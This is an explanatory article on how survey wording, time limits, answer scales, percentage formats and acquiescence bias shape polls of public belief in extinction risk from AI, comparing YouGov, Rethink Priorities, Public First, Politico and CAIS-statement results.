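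But a question about concern doesn't directly measure priority. In the survey that Jain presented for *The Argument*, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, although 27% thought extinction from AI was likely. That 27% included 25% of voters who didn't name AI, so only about 2% did both, and most of those who named AI did so for some other reason. The magazine's headline described the 25% as people who "don't care", which is unfair, because a voter limited to two issues could be very concerned about AI and still choose the cost of living and health care. Jain's explanation was that a danger remains theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can change quickly once they do.

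Some newer research measures these judgements separately. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026, which measured how great people thought the risk was, how confident they were and how much priority it deserved. People who attend a talk on AI risk are not representative of the public, but a national poll could use the same three measures.

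YouGov has another good reason to keep its wording, even if a clearer one exists, because changing the question would make new answers hard to compare with old ones. With the wording unchanged, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while concern among conservatives hardly moved, from 45% to 44%. People could read "concerned" in several ways in both years, so the ambiguity by itself can't easily explain a rise of 19 points in one group and none in the other.

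However, the fixed wording doesn't show what changed among liberals. They may now think extinction is more likely, or they may see the same chance as before and feel more strongly about it. The second possibility has a precedent in climate change. In a survey of 44,387 people in 23 countries, Gregersen and colleagues found that the same belief went with different amounts of worry depending on a person's politics. Their estimates imply that expecting mostly bad effects from climate change added about 0.5 points of worry on a five-point scale for people at the far left, and about 0.2 points for people at the far right. If AI is becoming a political issue in the same way, liberals and conservatives could give the same estimate of the danger and still fall on opposite sides of YouGov's cut point.

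## How do likelihood scales and time limits move the percentage?

Asking how *likely* AI is to end humanity is less ambiguous than asking how "concerned" people are, because respondents only have to judge whether the event will happen. The results still vary widely. In April 2023, YouGov found that 44% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end the human race. Later that month, Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, found 9% or 22%, depending on the time limit. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) and a Politico poll, covered in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), found majorities.

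| Poll | Time limit | Answers counted | Headline percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsey and Moss, April 2023 | 10 years | "Moderately likely" or above | 9% |
| Elsey and Moss, April 2023 | 50 years | "Moderately likely" or above | 22% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | None | "Somewhat likely" or "very likely" | 44% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | None | "Somewhat likely" or "very likely" | 53% |
| Politico, September 2026 | None | "Moderate" risk or above | 63% |

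### Ten years, fifty years or no limit

YouGov's poll of 1,000 adult citizens set no time limit, and 17% answered "very likely" and 27% "somewhat likely", while 10% said it was impossible.

Elsey and Moss asked the same people about two time limits, using the same answer options. 22% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely in the next 50 years, compared with 9% for the next 10 years. Differences in sample, date or response scale can't explain this 13-point gap, so it is the best evidence on how a time limit affects belief in extinction from AI. But the limits weren't randomised, and people who have just answered about 10 years can see that 50 is longer and may raise their second answer to look consistent. A split-ballot experiment, with each half of the sample seeing only one limit, might find a smaller difference.

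The percentage had to rise between the 10-year and 50-year questions, since anything that happens within 10 years also happens within 50. A person who sees a 5% chance of extinction in the next decade, and expects the danger to stay the same in each later decade, should see a chance of 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, over 50 years. A 10% chance in the first decade becomes 41%. The rise should be steeper for someone who expects AI to become more dangerous as it improves. Many people could therefore have moved from a low answer to a fairly high one, but most didn't, and "Not at all likely" was the most common answer for both periods.

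YouGov made a similar comparison in its own poll about the end of the human race from any cause. In that poll, 18% thought this at least somewhat likely within a decade and 51% within a millennium. The period was a hundred times longer, but fewer than three times as many people called the event likely. By the same arithmetic as before, a constant 1% risk per decade gives a 63% chance of extinction over a thousand years. So respondents take account of the time limit, but few can be working out how a small risk accumulates. Some may think humanity will be safe if it survives the next century or two.

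A time limit can also change how much more pessimistic younger adults seem than older ones. Among adults under 30, 30% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade, compared with 13% of those aged 65 and over. YouGov reported that the differences narrowed over longer periods.

### Why 22% and not 44%

Even with the longer limit of fifty years, Elsey and Moss found a figure only half of YouGov's. YouGov's question had no time limit, which may explain part of the remaining gap. The answer options also differed.

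YouGov offered two "likely" answers, "very" and "somewhat". Elsey and Moss used a scale that rose from "not at all likely" through "slightly likely", "moderately likely" and "highly likely" to at least one stronger answer, and their headline 22% counted only answers of "moderately likely" or above. Someone who sees a 15% chance of extinction could comfortably answer "slightly likely" and would not be counted in the 22%. With YouGov's options, the same person might have settled for "somewhat likely" and been counted in the 44%.

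The published results limit how much the cut point can matter. If 22% chose "moderately likely" or above, no more than 78% can have chosen the two lower answers. "Not at all likely" was the more popular of those two, so less than 39% must have chosen "slightly likely". Counting those answers too would raise the 50-year figure from 22% to less than 61%. YouGov's 44% is within that range, and the cut point alone could explain the whole gap between the polls if about 22% of people chose "slightly likely".

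Two similar questions about intelligence allow a rough check on the effect of the scales. Elsey and Moss also asked how likely AI was to "ultimately" become more intelligent than people, and 67% called this at least moderately likely. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence poll results*, published by March 2025, include nearly the same question with the word "eventually". In that poll, 13% said AI was already more intelligent, 25% said it was very likely to become so and 22% said it was somewhat likely, a total of 60%. Neither question had a time limit, and this time Elsey and Moss's supposedly stricter scale gave the higher figure.

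That makes it less likely that Rethink Priorities' scale or sample pushes every percentage down, and it strengthens the case that the time limit is one reason the extinction figures are low. But a cut point matters only when many people are close to it. On intelligence, 15% answered "not at all likely", which leaves at most 18% for "slightly likely". On extinction, twice as many could have answered "slightly likely". The scale may therefore have made little difference to the intelligence question and a large difference to the extinction question. The surveys may also have been nearly two years apart.

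The samples probably explain less. Elsey and Moss recruited their respondents on Prolific, where the invitation mentioned only "A survey about current attitudes" and offered about 93 cents for five minutes' work, so people can't have joined because they were interested in AI. Prolific's members might still be unusual because they spend so much time online, but when Elsey and Moss reweighted the answers to account for internet use, the results hardly changed. Infrequent users tended to be somewhat more concerned about AI, but there were too few of them to move the total much. An online panel can't reach people who never go online, but they made up only about 7% of US adults in 2021.

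### What people think other people believe

Another possibility is that respondents concealed their views. They might feel unhinged saying that AI will probably kill everyone, or naive dismissing the idea. Elsey and Moss tried to detect this by asking respondents to guess what share of the US population thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely in the next 10 years. People who won't admit to an embarrassing belief may still report honestly how common they think it is.

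Respondents chose from ranges, and 64% chose one between 0% and 20%. The most popular range was 0% to 10%, which includes the actual share who had given that answer for themselves, 9%. Elsey and Moss fitted a smooth curve to the responses and estimated a median guess of 13% and a mean of 18%.

If the guesses are a better guide than people's own answers, belief in extinction within a decade was somewhat more common than 9%. The mean guess exaggerates the difference, though, and the median guess is only 4 points higher than 9%. Mistakes about a small percentage tend to be too high, because guesses can't go below 0% but can go far above the true figure. For example, if four people guessed 4%, 10%, 16% and 42%, their median would be 13% and their mean 18%, mostly because of the 42% guess.

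Even that small difference could have a simpler cause than concealment. Elsey and Moss noted that people may overestimate how pessimistic others are, and that few respondents have ever had to guess this. They suggested comparing the guesses with a measure of how much each person wants to make a good impression. If the people who want this most show the largest gap between their own answer and their guess, concealment becomes a better explanation.

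Concealment would do little to explain why the two April polls disagreed. Respondents completed both online, without an interviewer, so embarrassment should have affected the answers to both about equally. The guesses also concern only the 10-year question, so they don't show whether anyone held back about the next 50 years.

### Two majorities in October 2025

The Yahoo/YouGov figure of 53% comes from a survey of 1,770 US adults conducted from 23 to 27 October 2025. Respondents rated several predictions about AI, and Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* lists the share who called each one somewhat or very likely.

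| Prediction | Somewhat or very likely |
|---|---|
| AI will be able to perform any intellectual task a human can | 64% |
| AI will become so advanced that humans can no longer control it | 63% |
| AI will continue to improve but never surpass human intelligence | 61% |
| AI will become advanced enough to help cure cancer and stop climate change | 60% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 53% |

A majority rated each of the five predictions likely, even though they describe very different futures. Since 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced to control, at least 24% must have called both likely. Likewise, at least 14% thought it likely both that AI would never surpass human intelligence and that it would destroy humanity.

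These answers don't strictly contradict each other. An army could use AI no cleverer than its generals to destroy humanity. Someone who has no idea whether AI will overtake people could also reasonably call both outcomes "somewhat likely". Respondents judged each prediction separately, so their answers didn't have to add up to 100%. If they had chosen one future from the list, at most one of the five could have had a majority.

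YouGov's earlier question makes the result on intelligence harder to explain. *Artificial Intelligence poll results* reports that 60% of Americans said AI was likely to become more intelligent than people or already was. In October 2025, 61% thought it likely that AI never would. Opinion could have reversed between the two polls, but that seems unlikely because AI was improving quickly. More probably, many people have no firm view and find either prediction plausible when they read it. Acquiescence may also contribute.

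A split-ballot experiment could settle this cheaply. In the same survey, Yahoo/YouGov randomly divided respondents for a question about demolishing the East Wing of the White House and showed only one half a quotation from President Trump in favour of the project. Disapproval was 57% without the quotation and 59% with it, so it made no detectable difference. Pollsters could similarly give one half the prediction that AI will never surpass human intelligence and the other half the prediction that it will, to measure how much the direction of the statement matters.

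The 53% is therefore weak support for Android Central's summary that "most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day". The main problem is that the total includes everyone who chose "somewhat likely", and people can choose that answer without expecting the event. The survey's margin of error of 3.1 points is a smaller problem, and means the true share could be anywhere from about 50% to 56%.

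Jerry Hildenbrand, the columnist who wrote the article, said he would have answered mostly as the majority did, then explained that AI "could potentially lead humanity down the path of extinction". He described a society full of convincing fakes, which he called a dystopian nightmare, and was unsure whether there would be any killer robots. He is only one person, but his explanation shows how someone can agree that AI *will* destroy humanity while meaning that it *might*, and while picturing something that many people would survive.

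The 53% is 9 points above YouGov's 44% from April 2023, a larger gap than sampling error would normally produce. Pessimism may well have grown, but the questions differ too much for the two figures to measure a trend. "Destroy humanity" is easier to read as including the ruin of society than the 2023 wording, "end the human race." Respondents in 2023 also rated AI alongside other possible causes of extinction, while the later poll listed the question with other predictions about AI.

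### How likely is "somewhat likely"?

YouGov's April 2023 poll is good evidence that many respondents use "somewhat likely" for chances well below half. In it, 70% said nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 62% said the same about an act of God, so at least 32% must have given both answers. Humanity can end only once, so two separate causes can't each have a better than even chance of ending it. Some religious respondents may have treated the two as one event by seeing nuclear war as an act of God. The others must have applied "somewhat likely" to at least one event that, to be consistent, they should have thought would probably not happen.

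The poll's questions with time limits suggest the same thing. Only 51% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end from any cause within a thousand years, so at least 19% called extinction from nuclear weapons likely but didn't call extinction from any cause likely within that time. Some of them were unsure about the thousand years, and a few may have expected a nuclear war after that. Others probably meant that nuclear weapons are capable of ending humanity. People who called AI somewhat likely to end the human race may have meant the same about AI.

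Whether a respondent chooses a vague term probably also depends on the other options. Suppose Dana thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will end humanity. On Elsey and Moss's scale, "slightly likely" fits her view, and their headline percentage excludes that answer. AIPI's scale had nothing between "not at all" and "somewhat likely", so with the same opinion she would probably have chosen "somewhat likely" and been counted among those who think extinction is likely.

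The number of options on each side of the scale can also matter. If a scale has three degrees of "likely" and only one of "unlikely", a respondent may assume that most people fall in the "likely" range and that the mildest "likely" option is a cautious choice. If both sides have the same number of options, choosing that answer looks more like taking a side. An experiment with both versions could measure the difference, but comparing existing polls can't, because their scales differ in so many other ways.

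A pollster could reduce the confusion by defining the words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does this in its reports, where "likely" means a chance of at least 66%. By that definition, nobody could consistently say that humanity was likely to end through nuclear weapons and also likely to end through a separate act of God. But respondents would have to remember the definitions, and some would still use the words as they do in conversation. Asking for a percentage avoids the labels but creates other problems.

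### One poll, several headlines

The choice of cut point was especially important in the Politico poll. Public First conducted the poll online with 2,064 US adults between 13 and 15 September 2026, days after prominent warnings from within the AI industry. According to The Express Tribune, 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. The remaining 15% presumably didn't know.

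A journalist could truthfully report that 17% of Americans are almost certain AI will destroy humanity, that 37% see at least a significant risk, or that 63% see at least a moderate one. Counting people who saw a very small risk would raise the figure further. If they made up 15 of Landymore's 22 points, for example, it would be 78%. That figure would sound alarming even though it included people who think the chance is one in a million.

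The outlets that covered the poll all based their headlines on the 63% but described it differently. The Express Tribune, which carried a story by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, reported that a majority "see risk". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gave the exact number but described the response as fear rather than perceived risk. Landymore, writing for the technology site Futurism, used the strongest word, "terrified". Both Landymore and The Express Tribune also rounded the total up to "about two-thirds". The three shares add up to 63%, and even if all three had been rounded down, the true total would be below 65%.

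"Terrified" is a poor description of people who answered "moderate". The poll also found less support for a pause than one would expect if 63% of the country were terrified. Asked to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% chose a pause. At least 15% of adults therefore saw a moderate or greater risk that AI could destroy humanity and still did not choose a pause. Some of them may have doubted that a pause would work.

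Landymore also wrote that people saw a moderate *chance* of destruction, where The Express Tribune had a moderate *risk*. People can answer differently depending on which word is used. A surgeon might call a 2% chance of death a significant risk, because death is so serious, but few people would call 2% a significant chance. Dana could likewise think that a 10% chance of losing all of humanity is a significant risk, or even an enormous one. A scale of risk therefore mixes likelihood with severity to some extent, which is also what makes "concerned" hard to interpret. The top answer, "almost certain", describes only likelihood, so respondents who went up the scale moved from judging the size of a danger to judging whether it was real.

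That may be why the poll is easier to reconcile with others once "moderate" is left out. Jain's figure for voters who thought extinction from AI likely was 27%. This falls between Politico's 17% who were almost certain and the 37% who saw at least a significant risk, as one would expect if some people use "significant" for a likely event and others for an unlikely but terrible one. The two polls covered different populations and were taken a summer of news apart, so the match may be partly luck. Still, the contrast between 27% and 63% suggests a much larger disagreement about American opinion than the full set of answers supports.

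Whether the poll shows a political divide also depends on which answers are counted. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. But Landymore reported that the "almost certain" group was evenly split between Harris and Trump voters.

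## What do people say when asked for a percentage?

Pollsters can avoid vague answers such as "somewhat likely" by asking people for a number. On 2 and 3 June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by the year 2100. The mean answer was 26%, the median was 15% and the most common answer was about 1%. An estimated 13% of the public would have answered exactly zero. A headline reporting the mean would give a very different impression from one reporting the most common answer, even though both figures describe the same responses.

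### Mean, median and most common answer

The mean is the total of all the answers divided by the number of people, and the median is the middle answer when they are put in order. Suppose ten people give these percentages:

0, 1, 1, 3, 10, 20, 35, 50, 60, 80

The ten answers add up to 260, so the mean is 26%. The two middle answers are 10 and 20, so the median is 15%. Nobody in the group gave either of those figures. The most common answer is 1%, and one person in ten said zero. These invented answers closely match Rethink Priorities' results.

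Answers like these are skewed, meaning that most are low and a minority are much higher. The four highest answers account for 225 of the 260 points. If the person who said 80% had said 100%, the mean would rise to 28%, but the median and the most common answer would stay the same.

The headline "Americans see a one-in-four chance of extinction" would therefore be misleading. Six of the ten people gave a lower number, and more than half of the respondents in the real poll must have too, because half answered about 15% or less. Rethink Priorities gave a similar warning about the mean and recommended showing the spread of answers.

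The median of 15% also doesn't show how high the answers in the upper half were. It would be the same whether everyone in that half had answered 16% or 100%. But the overall mean was 26%, and people in the lower half can't have averaged more than 15%, so those in the upper half must have averaged at least 37%. A headline that mentioned only the most common answer would leave out the many Americans who gave high numbers.

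Experts' answers are skewed too, so skew in the public's answers isn't a sign that people misunderstood the question. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compares chatbots' estimates with those of 1,321 AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The researchers' median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

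### What the numbers imply about "somewhat likely"

In April 2023, 44% of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to end the human race. Rethink Priorities' percentages show how that could happen even if fewer than 44% of people expected extinction. If half the public puts the chance at 15% or more, a slightly smaller share, such as 44%, would put it above some slightly higher figure. Suppose that figure is 20%. If everyone above 20% called extinction "somewhat likely" or "very likely", and everyone else chose a lower answer, YouGov would get its 44% even if nobody thought extinction more likely than not. In the invented group, five of the ten people answered 20% or more, but only two went above 50%.

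This is only a rough translation because the time horizons differ. YouGov set no time limit, and someone who sees a 15% chance by 2100 may see a larger chance over the whole future.

Time limits also help to reconcile the June poll with Rethink Priorities' own poll in April, when an estimated 66% called extinction in the next decade "not at all likely". Someone who sees a 15% chance by 2100, and expects the annual risk to stay constant, should see a chance of 1 − 0.85^(50/77), or 10%, over 50 years and 2% over 10 years. Many people would call 10% "slightly likely" and 2% "not at all likely". The same person could therefore have dismissed the danger in April and given the median answer in June without a change of mind.

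Few people seem to rule out extinction entirely. The share who would answer zero, 13%, is close to the 10% who told YouGov that it was impossible.

### Public First's much lower answers

Other pollsters have asked for a probability and got much lower answers. In March 2023, Public First asked 2,052 US adults for the probability that advanced AI could drive humanity extinct within a hundred years. Among people who gave an opinion, about half put the chance below 1%, so the median was about 1%. Only 26% put it at 10% or more, compared with at least half in Rethink Priorities' poll less than three months later.

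Public First's question had the longer time limit and used the weaker verb "could", both of which should have raised its figures. A change in opinion probably doesn't explain the gap either, because everyday worry about AI barely changed from April to June, even though the CAIS statement came out between the two polls. But Rethink Priorities showed its respondents the statement, which may have made extinction seem more plausible to them.

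The answer format could also have mattered. People who think the risk is tiny can easily pick "below 1 in 100" from a list of ranges, but if they are asked for a percentage, they have to think of a number like 0.1% themselves.

Public First's results also imply a different match between percentages and verbal answers. If they are right, YouGov's 44% would have to include people who put the chance between 1% and 10%, as well as those who put it above 20%.

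The British results were almost identical. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and Ali, 2023) reported on Public First's poll of 2,003 UK adults that same month. Around half of those with an opinion again put the chance below 1 in 100, and 27% put it at 10% or more. When people with no opinion are included, the 27% falls to 21%, which implies that about a fifth of people didn't give a probability.

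The campaign group PauseAI gives a different number for Britain. Its *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks* reports that Public First found UK citizens "think there's a 9% probability" of extinction from AI, but doesn't specify whether this is a mean or a median. It is very unlikely to be the median, because around half of the answers were below 1%. It could be the mean. If the 27% in the top group averaged 30% and everyone else averaged 1%, the overall mean would be 0.27 × 30 + 0.73 × 1, or about 9%. In that case, a writer could truthfully sum up the British answers with 1%, 9%, 21% or 27%.

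People who gave a low number didn't always dismiss the idea of advanced AI. Among Britons who thought extinction from AI highly unlikely, only 12% said that advanced AI wouldn't be developed within a hundred years, while 61% thought that something else was more likely to destroy human civilisation.

### Graduates and a Harvard audience

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed members of the public alongside a 2022 forecasting tournament. They put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 2% from AI and 5% from any cause, according to Ezra Karger, who worked on the project, in the 2024 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. But the respondents were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, according to Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute.

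Recent figures for the general public are hard to find. Kauk's paper, dated November 2026, still cites Rethink Priorities' June 2023 poll for public estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* has newer figures, from the audience at the Harvard book talk in March 2026. Before the talk, their median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. But they had chosen to attend a talk on AI risk, and the question also covered permanent and severe "disempowerment", which people could survive.

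| Sample | Outcome | Time limit | Median | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours (Karger), graduates, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 2% | |
| Public First, US adults, March 2023 | Advanced AI "could" cause extinction | 100 years | About 1% | 26% gave at least 10% |
| Dupont and colleagues, UK adults, March 2023 | Advanced AI "could" cause extinction | 100 years | About 1% | 27% gave at least 10% |
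| Rethink Priorities, US adults, June 2023 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 15% | Mean 26% |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk*, Harvard audience, March 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 40–60% range | Mean 50.5% |

### Round numbers, fifty-fifty and tiny chances

Most answers to questions about probability are multiples of 5 or 10, so small differences in wording matter. Changing "at least 10%" to "more than 10%", for example, excludes everyone who says exactly 10%. Public First's first UK report used "at least". In the next one, Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024) reported that 24% of UK adults saw a "greater than 10% chance" of a superintelligence causing extinction within 100 years. This was 3 points higher than the 21% of all adults in 2023, but the two figures can't establish a trend because both the threshold and the description of the AI had changed.

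Rounding distorts answers most at the bottom of the scale. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000 and wants to give a whole number has to say either 0%, which means no risk, or 1%, which is 100 times their estimate. Some of the people who gave the most common answer in Rethink Priorities' survey may have meant only that the chance was tiny.

An answer of 50% can mean either that someone has thought about the question and considers the odds even, or that they have no idea. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race in words rather than percentages, 16% were unsure about the next decade and 19% about the next millennium. If a percentage question doesn't let such people say they don't know, they may be tempted to answer 50%. In the invented group of ten, removing one person who said 50% for that reason would lower the mean from 26% to 23% and the median from 15% to 10%.

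People also tend to overstate very small chances. In Public First's 2024 poll, about 14% of adults saw a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from an asteroid, ten points lower than the share for AI. The impact that killed off the dinosaurs happened some 66 million years ago, and one such event in that time suggests a chance of roughly 1 in 660,000 per century. A 10% chance is more than 60,000 times as high.

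### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

The Forecasting Research Institute tested how much people's estimates of small probabilities depend on how the question is asked. It went back to the people who had put extinction from AI at 2% and showed them the odds of some rarer events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. It then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X" instead of giving a percentage. Their median estimate fell to 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI by 2100, and to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

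The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. No plausible change in the news could have caused that, but the experiment doesn't show which part of the new method did. The institute introduced the examples and the "1 in X" format together, and it re-interviewed the same people instead of randomly assigning them to one of the two methods.

The lower number isn't necessarily closer to what people believe. Taken literally, it means that AI is a hundred times less likely to wipe out humanity than lightning is to kill a given person. The examples of rare events may have led respondents to think that a very small number was expected. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the rarest examples, and several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger thought these people might be bad at judging small chances, or might just be trying to say that the risk is very low.

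Examples can also push estimates up. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than 1 in a million, then raised her guess to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. That was close to the answer Karger had in mind, about 1 in 50,000. One person's guess is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a comparison can correct an estimate as well as distort it.

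### How much precision the answers can bear

Percentages have advantages over words. A reader can tell that 15% is more than 10%, but not whether one person's "somewhat likely" is more than another's "moderately likely". Percentages also let readers compare answers to questions with different time limits, as in the calculation from 2100 back to the next decade. If the pollster publishes the full spread of answers, readers can choose their own cutoff.

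A percentage can look more exact than the thinking behind it. Rethink Priorities cautioned that respondents may not understand well what their percentages imply, and expected the answers to depend heavily on the question and the answer options. Even people used to weighing evidence can give surprising numbers. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about extinction from AI and then put the chance at about 15%. That is also the median from June 2023, so some of the people who gave that answer may have meant it as reassurance.

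Respondents with no view of their own could now also repeat a number they have heard. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10–20% and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. It also quotes a 25% estimate from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, but his was for things going "really, really badly". If answers near 20% become more common, that might reflect the spread of such estimates, with little change in how much danger people see.

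Asking the same people about several dangers, as Rethink Priorities proposed in 2023, partly solves this problem. If people exaggerate all small chances to a similar degree, the order in which they rank the dangers is still informative even when the percentages are unreliable. For example, in Public First's 2024 poll, the share who saw a greater than 10% chance of extinction was about 34% for climate change, 24% for AI and 14% for an asteroid.

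Researchers can also test the method on questions with known answers, such as how many people die from lightning or falling fridges, since they can't check forecasts of extinction this way. Karger described an experiment of this kind, in which early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking about rare events produce more accurate answers than others.

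## Do agree/disagree questions inflate belief in AI extinction risk?

Some pollsters have asked people whether they agree with a sentence about AI and extinction. The best-known example is the CAIS statement, which calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reported that 59% of US adults agreed with it in June 2023. A month later, the AI Policy Institute found 70% agreement among voters.

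Acquiescence probably raised both figures, because some of the people who agreed would have agreed with almost any statement. Experiments on other topics suggest that it raised them by a few points. Treating agreement as a belief that AI is likely to cause extinction is a much larger error, since the statement is about priorities and gives no probability.

### How many people agree with anything?

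University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Tipping scales*, an article on survey methods, estimates that roughly 10% of respondents tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* says this tendency is more common among people with less education or less information, and worse when an interviewer asks the questions. YouGov says it is also more common among people with no strong opinion on the topic. In 2023, many respondents had probably never considered whether AI could cause extinction, so some may have given non-attitudes, agreeing with the CAIS statement simply because it was in front of them.

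Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, refer to more than five decades of research on people's tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. As early as 1960, political scientists warned that this tendency could undermine studies of authoritarian personalities, because less educated people agreed more readily with the statements in the questionnaires.

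Researchers can measure acquiescence with a split-ballot experiment in which half the respondents see the opposite statement. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, re-examined an experiment of this kind from December 2020. Some respondents read that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, and others read that he had not. Anyone who believed in the endorsement should have agreed with the first statement or disagreed with the second, so both versions should have shown the same level of belief. Across a series of political claims, measured belief was 15 points higher when respondents could express it by agreeing rather than disagreeing.

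Cruz and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025 on two online panels. The wording changed answers by 12 points on the original experiment's platform and by only 5 points on a better one. They concluded that careless and dishonest respondents had caused much of the effect on the first platform. People there who claimed to have a postgraduate degree seemed especially likely to agree. On a claim about pets being eaten in Springfield, Ohio, the wording changed this group's answers by nearly 25 points, but on the better panel it made no significant difference at any level of education.

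In their June poll, Elsey and Moss used two attention checks, which are questions designed to catch people who aren't reading, and excluded anyone who failed either. That should have reduced acquiescence, but it doesn't guarantee that the rate was as low as 5%.

Another test compares an agree/disagree question with an item-specific question, whose answers name the thing being measured. *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, a literature review, gives the example of asking "How good or bad is your health?" instead of whether people agree that their health is good. It cites several studies in which item-specific questions produced better measurements.

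YouGov ran a test of this kind in Britain, on whether the government was doing enough to help Ukraine. It randomly gave respondents one of three questions:

- When the question asked only whether people agreed that the government was not doing enough, 22% agreed.
- When it asked whether they agreed or disagreed, 24% agreed.
- When it asked whether the government was doing too little, too much or about the right amount, 17% chose "too little".

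Adding "or disagree" to the question didn't lower the figure. Replacing the agree/disagree format lowered it by 5 to 7 points, although some of that drop may have come from offering "about the right amount" as a comfortable middle answer.

### Estimating acquiescence from a reversed statement

A simple model shows how much acquiescence matters. Suppose that a share *a* of respondents always agree and the rest answer truthfully. If a share *t* of people really support the statement, the share who agree with it is

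*A* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*t*

Now suppose that a random half of the sample sees the reversed statement. Those who always agree still do, and so do the truthful people who reject the original. Agreement with the reversed statement is then

*B* = *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *t*)

The two agreement rates add up to *A* + *B* = 2*a* + (1 − *a*) = 1 + *a*. Without acquiescence, they would add up to 100%, so any excess is the share of people who always agree.

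In a hypothetical poll, 59% agree with the CAIS statement and 51% agree with its opposite. The total is 110%, so *a* is 10%. True support is then (0.59 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90, or about 54%. This is only 5 points below the measured 59%, although a tenth of the sample always agrees, because under the model about half of those people would have supported the statement anyway.

If respondents can also choose a neutral answer, the two agreement rates no longer have to add up to 1 + *a*, but subtracting disagreement with the reversed statement from agreement with the original still gives *a*. Cruz and colleagues made this comparison, so their results of 15, 12 and 5 points are estimates of *a*. YouGov's Ukraine test gives similar estimates. If the true figure is 17%, agreement of 22% implies that *a* is about 6%, and agreement of 24% implies about 8%.

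The table shows what true support would be for several levels of agreement.

| Share who agree | True support if 5% always agree | If 10% always agree | If 15% always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 21% | 17% | 12% |
| 59% | 57% | 54% | 52% |
| 70% | 68% | 67% | 65% |
| 80% | 79% | 78% | 76% |

Acquiescence distorts low figures most. If 15% of people always agree, a result of 25% is about double the true figure, while a result of 80% is only 4 points too high. Pollsters therefore have more reason to avoid agree/disagree questions when asking about a rare belief, such as that AI will definitely kill everyone, than about a common one.

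The model is crude because it treats agreement as a fixed habit. The same person may agree automatically with a statement about an unfamiliar treaty but think carefully about one on local schools. Offering a "not sure" option may not prevent automatic agreement, since Cruz and colleagues found some evidence that, on the better panel, the wording mattered most when they offered one.

### "Agree" and "support"

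Elsey and Moss asked about the CAIS statement in two ways, and the results were almost identical.

| Format | In favour | Neutral | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree | 59% | 12% | 26% |
| Support or oppose | 58% | 18% | 22% |

The match between the two figures doesn't rule out acquiescence, because both questions asked people to endorse a sentence that somebody else had written. A person who agrees with any statement they are shown will probably also say they support it. If 10% of the sample did both, the two figures would be too high by about the same amount and would still match.

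The same people also answered both questions, so some may have repeated their first answer to be consistent. Elsey and Moss randomised the order of the questions and whether the options ran from negative to positive or the reverse. This prevented a fixed order from favouring one format or one end of the scale, but it couldn't remove a tendency to say yes to both questions. The comparison does show that the word "agree" didn't cause the high figure. Opposition was 4 points lower than disagreement, which suggests that some people who disagree with the statement are reluctant to say they oppose it.

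No pollster appears to have tried a reversed or item-specific version of the CAIS statement. Reversing it would be awkward, because people who disagreed that AI risk "should not be a global priority" would have to work through a double negative, which Pew advises pollsters to avoid. For an item-specific version, pollsters could ask how high a priority governments should give to preventing extinction from AI, with answers from "top priority" to "not a priority". They could also offer two opposing statements and ask which is closer to the respondent's view, as Pew recommends.

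Some researchers already ask about AI in this way. The questionnaire for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks whether AI presents "an opportunity or a risk to human society", on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". But it also asks whether people agree or disagree that AI requires regulation.

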